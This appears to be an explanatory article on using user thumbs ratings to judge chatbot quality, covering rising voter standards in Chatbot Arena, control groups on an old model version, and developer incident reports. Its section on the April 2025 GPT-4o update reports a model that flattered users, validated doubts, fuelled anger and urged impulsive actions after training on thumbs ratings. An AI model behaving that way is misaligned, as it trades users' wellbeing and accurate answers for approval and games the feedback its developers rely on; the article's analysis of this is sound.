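where q_a and q_b are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts. To measure the change over time, they fitted

chance of "both are bad" = α_pair + β × months since May 2023

The term α_pair gives each pair its own starting level, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models change over time. They estimated β at 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Even without a regression, "both are bad" became more common in all fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period. It rose from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, with the late votes coming about five months after the early ones on average.

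They then repeated the estimate in ways that would shrink it if something other than the voters were responsible.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Same pair, easy English questions with no follow-up | 1.30 points |
| Same pair, dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 points |
| Same pair, between changes to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 points |
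| Same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 points |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

Individual voters became harsher, so a changing pool of voters can't explain the whole rise. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests a gradual change rather than a momentary reaction.

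The voters' preferences between models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner had no clear trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but in months with few votes.

Users' rising standards can hide a chatbot's progress. Across all Arena comparisons, including those with newer models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start, counting a tie as half a win. A chatbot company could likewise see a flat positivity rate while its chatbot's answers improved considerably.

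There is strong evidence that verdicts became harsher, but the cause and exact size of the change are less certain. The same pair of models faced different questions over time, and because the log contains no questions or answers, controls for language and difficulty may not capture every difference between them. Only eight of the 40 models checked kept a stable answer length. Some of the others may have received different kinds of questions or run with different settings. The rise was smaller among pairs of stable models, at 1.16 points a month, and among pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months, at 1.10 points.

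The "same voter" figures rely on network addresses, which several people can share. The average quality of models on the site also rose at an almost constant rate, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from anything else that grew over those months. The votes also can't distinguish a higher standard from closer reading. This matters because closer readers would catch more errors, so their ratings would become a better guide to accuracy even as the positivity rate fell.

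Arena's voters chose to compare AI models and judged two answers at a time. Thumbs ratings in an ordinary chatbot could drift faster or slower, so a company needs to measure the drift among its own users rather than subtract 1.71 points a month from its figures.

### Keeping an unchanged model in service

Chen and colleagues also tested a way to remove the drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly shift in verdicts from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

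A chatbot company can apply the same idea by keeping one old version in service for a small random group of users. These numbers are invented:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Most users | Version 5: 82% | Version 7: 80% |
| Control group | Version 5: 82% | Version 5: 77% |

Users like version 7 better than version 5 by 3 points. Without the control group, it would appear to be 2 points worse, because ratings of the unchanged version fell by 5 points over the same months. The company doesn't need to know how much of that drop came from rising standards, harder questions or a redesigned button, as long as the cause affected both groups equally.

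For a single upgrade, an ordinary randomised comparison over a few weeks works as well as the lasting control group. The lasting group is useful for comparing versions released many months apart, and it also measures the drift itself. It needs a fair number of users, because measuring a 77% rate to within 1 point takes about 6,800 ratings, which means 1.1 million answers if users rate 0.6% of them.

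The old version must keep the same settings, including its search tools and system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). Its accuracy can still change. A model without web search will give more outdated answers about current prices or office holders as months pass, and users may rightly dislike them. Experts should therefore grade a sample of the control group's answers too, or the company should exclude questions whose answers change over time.

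Keeping people on an old model also deprives them of improvements, which is hard to justify if the new version fixes dangerous medical advice. Members of the control group may leave or grow resentful when they hear about features they don't have. An alternative, which Chen and colleagues call a stricter anchor, is to have people rate a fixed set of saved questions and answers. A company could show the same set to a new random sample of consenting users every few months, though people may care less about answers to questions they didn't ask.

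A company should also keep the unadjusted rate. If users now need more from a chatbot, the adjusted rate measures whether the product has improved, but the company needs the unadjusted rate to tell whether it satisfies them.

### A more agreeable model

Random assignment and an unchanged control group don't remove the effect of a more agreeable tone, because the tone is part of the new version. The best-documented example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

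OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

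Before launch, tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. OpenAI also ran a randomised trial with a small share of users, and the results suggested that they liked the model. The measures in such trials include thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look specifically for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

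The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

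OpenAI launched the update partly because users reacted well to it, then withdrew it within days. The trial was a weak safeguard because thumbs ratings were both part of the training and one of the usual measures of success. A model trained to earn more likes may earn them even if its answers are no better. The case does not measure accuracy, however, because OpenAI published neither positivity rates nor accuracy results for the update. Much of the behaviour it describes, such as encouraging an impulsive decision, also involves no factual error.

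To check whether agreeableness explains a rise in ratings, a company can ask both versions the same questions, worded to include a true claim, a false claim or no claim from the user. A question with a false claim might be "Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1919, didn't they?" If the new version endorses false claims more often, it has become more sycophantic on such questions. The company can then compare the rating change in conversations where users stated a view with the change in other conversations. Suppose the share of positive ratings rises from 80% to 88% in the first group and from 80% to 81% in the second. If experts find no improvement in accuracy in the first group, greater agreeableness is a likely reason for its higher ratings.

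OpenAI now says it will treat problems with hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

### When users notice problems that tests miss

In three later cases, by contrast, users complained while internal tests looked normal, and investigators eventually found faults. A company that blamed every such complaint on rising expectations would have missed those faults.

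Anthropic had three overlapping infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of them affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour, and that each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two resolved issues, and the final account later described three.

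Tibo attributes the complaints about Codex to a combination of small faults and changes in how people used it. The complaints increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025, although OpenAI's main product measures did not immediately show a problem. Engineers found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence, but they found no single large fault. More sessions had also grown so long that Codex had to summarise the earlier conversation, and the team's tests confirmed that repeated summaries reduced performance.

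In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, caused similar confusion. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains each one:

| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
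| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own use and tests didn't reproduce the problems. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction.

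These are the developers' own accounts, and they concern complaints rather than positivity rates. They still show a weakness in comparing ratings by model version, because a model can perform differently under the same name after its settings, hardware or instructions change. The log should record all three for each answer.

An overall average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a bug affects 2% of rated answers and lowers their positivity rate from 80% to 40%. The overall rate falls by only 0.8 points, and reducing the margin of error to that size would take about 19,000 ratings before the bug and another 19,000 after it. Breaking the ratings down by hardware type or software release would reveal the 40-point drop with far fewer ratings, provided the log identifies the affected group.
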